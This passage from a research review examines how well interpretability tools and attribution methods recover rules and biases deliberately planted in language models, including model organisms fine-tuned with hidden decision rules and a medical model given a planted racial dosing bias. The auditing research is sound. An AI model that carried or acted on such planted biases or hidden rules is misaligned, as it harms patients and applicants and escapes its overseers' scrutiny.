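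Even RelP's scores are hard to interpret for a single model. The price had an average score of 7.3 in models that ignored it, while the number of seats had an average score of 7.7 in models that used it. Comparing the same field's scores across many models makes the difference between using and ignoring it clear, but someone investigating one real model cannot do that.

Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent try to improve on these methods. After 78 attempts over about 25 hours, the agent raised accuracy on the car models from RelP's 80.7% to 82.7%, mainly by combining and presenting existing information better. It found no new kind of internal evidence that helped.

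### Damaged models and unplanted behaviour

Fine-tuning can change more than the decision rule. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied this in "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. They took the rules from 80 *Pando* car models that had not been trained to give reasons, and planted them in new models using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The original models kept about 86% of the base model's chat quality, and the new ones kept about 94%. One original model gave no reason when asked for one, so a missing explanation may be a side effect of training.

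The damage may also have affected the results for some tools. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities improved most, although this is only a correlation. Wang and colleagues found no such correlation for most of the other tools.

They also found that the investigator's results could vary widely between runs. When it used RelP on the same depth-3 model five times, it wrote a different rule almost every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. On a depth-1 model, its accuracy was perfect in all five runs. *Pando* averages over 240 models per condition, so its results are less sensitive to this variation than a result for a single model.

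Wang and colleagues planted biases, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients, in a model that answers medical questions. They trained only the model's answers, not its reasoning. An investigator without access to the model's internals tended to score higher on models whose step-by-step reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). All three internal tools they tried helped with the racial bias. For an age bias, a tool that steers the model towards honesty lowered the investigator's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

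It is uncertain whether success on planted rules carries over to behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an investigator to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

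Three tools that read internal states did not improve these predictions, although all three had been useful in earlier tests with planted behaviour. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's outputs included a cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient methods, so their result is consistent with *Pando*, where tools that read internal states also added little.

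### Rules stated in the prompt

Putting the rule in the prompt avoids fine-tuning. Delaunay's benchmark uses routine medical notes that a model would normally give less than a 2% probability of needing immediate care. The prompt includes an instruction to classify a note as "immediate" if it contains a code word such as "velvet". The 86 cases cover six types of rule: one code word, one code word in a different letter case, either of two code words, any of three, both of two, and one code word next to a decoy. For each case, the model answers a three-way question about urgency and a true-or-false question about immediate care, for a total of 172 answers.

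The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, followed the rule in 33.7% of its answers. It followed all the OR rules on the true-or-false question but failed on AND rules and on the three-way question. A model with 4 billion parameters followed the rule in 91.3% of answers, two with 9 billion in 88.4% and 94.2%, and one with 27 billion in 96.5%. Size alone does not explain these differences, since one of the 9-billion models did worse than the 4-billion one.

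Every case contains the words that should trigger the rule, so a model that answered "immediate" whenever the prompt contained such an instruction would also be counted as following the rule. Deleting words from the note can reveal this behavior. In the single-word cases that Delaunay scored, deleting the code word reduced the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01.

Delaunay scored explanations only where the model had followed the rule, because an explanation should not name a code word that the model ignored. The scores cover four models and exclude the largest. Delaunay describes them as covering all the rule-following answers from these models, but the counts add up to 148, while the reported rates would give about 529, so it is unclear how the answers were selected.

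Zhong and colleagues preferred fine-tuning to stating the rule in the prompt because a tool might find a stated rule simply by reading it. Delaunay's attribution methods score only the words of the note, but a program could still find nearly all the code words there by searching for those quoted in the instruction, without running the model. A high score therefore does not by itself show that a method reveals anything about the model.

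### Removing one word or many

The table shows the share of each method's k top-ranked words that were code words, where k is the number of code words in the note.

| Rule | Deleting one word at a time | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word, in either letter case | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Either of two | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Any of three | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
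| Both of two | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.231 |
| One, next to a decoy | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

A version of KernelSHAP that uses log-odds did equally well except on the AND rules, where it scored 0.981. The random rankings vary more than would be expected by chance for so many answers, so they probably come from very few random draws.

Deleting one word at a time works badly when another word is enough to produce the same answer, as in the earlier "1 OR 1" example. Suppose the prompt tells a model to refuse any loan application that mentions "velvet" or "cobalt", and an application contains both. The model still refuses if either word is deleted alone, so both words get a score near zero. In Delaunay's two-word cases, the probability stayed between 0.97 and 0.999 after one deletion. The method still found many of the code words because even a slight fall can be larger than the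 change from deleting an irrelevant word.

KernelSHAP deletes groups of words, so it also tries the application without either code word. It gives the most weight to versions that keep very few or nearly all of the words. When a version keeps just one word, the model refuses the loan if that word is "velvet" or "cobalt" and grants it otherwise, so both code words stand out. Each gets half the credit, as calculated earlier for OR rules.

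LIME also deletes groups of words, but it gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. If a version keeps a random 80% of the words, the chance that all three code words are gone is less than 1%, so the answer almost never changes. This probably explains why LIME did even worse than single deletions on the three-word rules.

Deleting single words worked better than deleting groups in another of Delaunay's tests. The notes contained planted warning signs, such as very low blood pressure, and some also had alarming but irrelevant sentences about worried relatives. The smallest model had to judge urgency from its own medical knowledge. About 56% of the top words from single deletions were in the sentences with warning signs, compared with 49% for KernelSHAP and 33% for random rankings. Delaunay points out that most of these notes had only one or two warning signs, so there was less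 redundancy to distort the single-deletion rankings.

### Pretraining, wording and internal routes

Choosing a baseline, already a problem with tables, is harder with text. Deleting "not" from "has not sent the documents" changes the documents' status from missing to complete instead of hiding it. Replacing a word with a placeholder avoids this but gives the model text unlike its normal input. In Delaunay's test on pairs of sentences, removing KernelSHAP's top words lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.66 when he deleted them and 0.58 when he used a placeholder.

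In text, stand-in features take the form of correlated wording. A letter about missing documents may also say "please send your payslips" and "we tried to call you". A model can use any of these phrases, so a rule with one condition can behave like an OR rule when the explainer deletes words. *Pando* reduces this problem by stating each field once and adding up the scores of the words in that field.

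If the planted rule is to refuse loan applications that mention bankruptcy, a pretrained model's refusal may come from the rule or from what the model already associated with bankruptcy. A model trained from scratch on the loan table does not have this problem. The tester can run the original model on the same applications to see how it decides without the rule. Delaunay's code words, such as "velvet", largely avoid the problem but make the rule less realistic. *Pando*'s car fields are more natural, but prior associations seem to affect some tools. The logit lens tended to score a car's colour higher in models that ignored it than in models that used it, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to pretraining.

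The tester also doesn't know how a language model computes its answer. A planted rule specifies which fields should matter, but the model could reach the same decisions through many different internal computations. *Pando* can therefore test whether a circuit diagram helps an investigator predict the model's decisions, but not whether the diagram is correct.

A short rule that reproduces most of a model's decisions does not show which variables the model uses either. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted such rules from the internal states of fine-tuned language models on six yes-or-no tasks. One-variable rules matched 76.7% of the models' decisions on average, and 16-variable rules matched 88.8%. But a rule based on the amount and phone calls matches 95% of the decisions of a loan model that never uses the calls. To find out whether a model uses a variable, the tester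 has to change that variable inside the network and see whether the decision changes.
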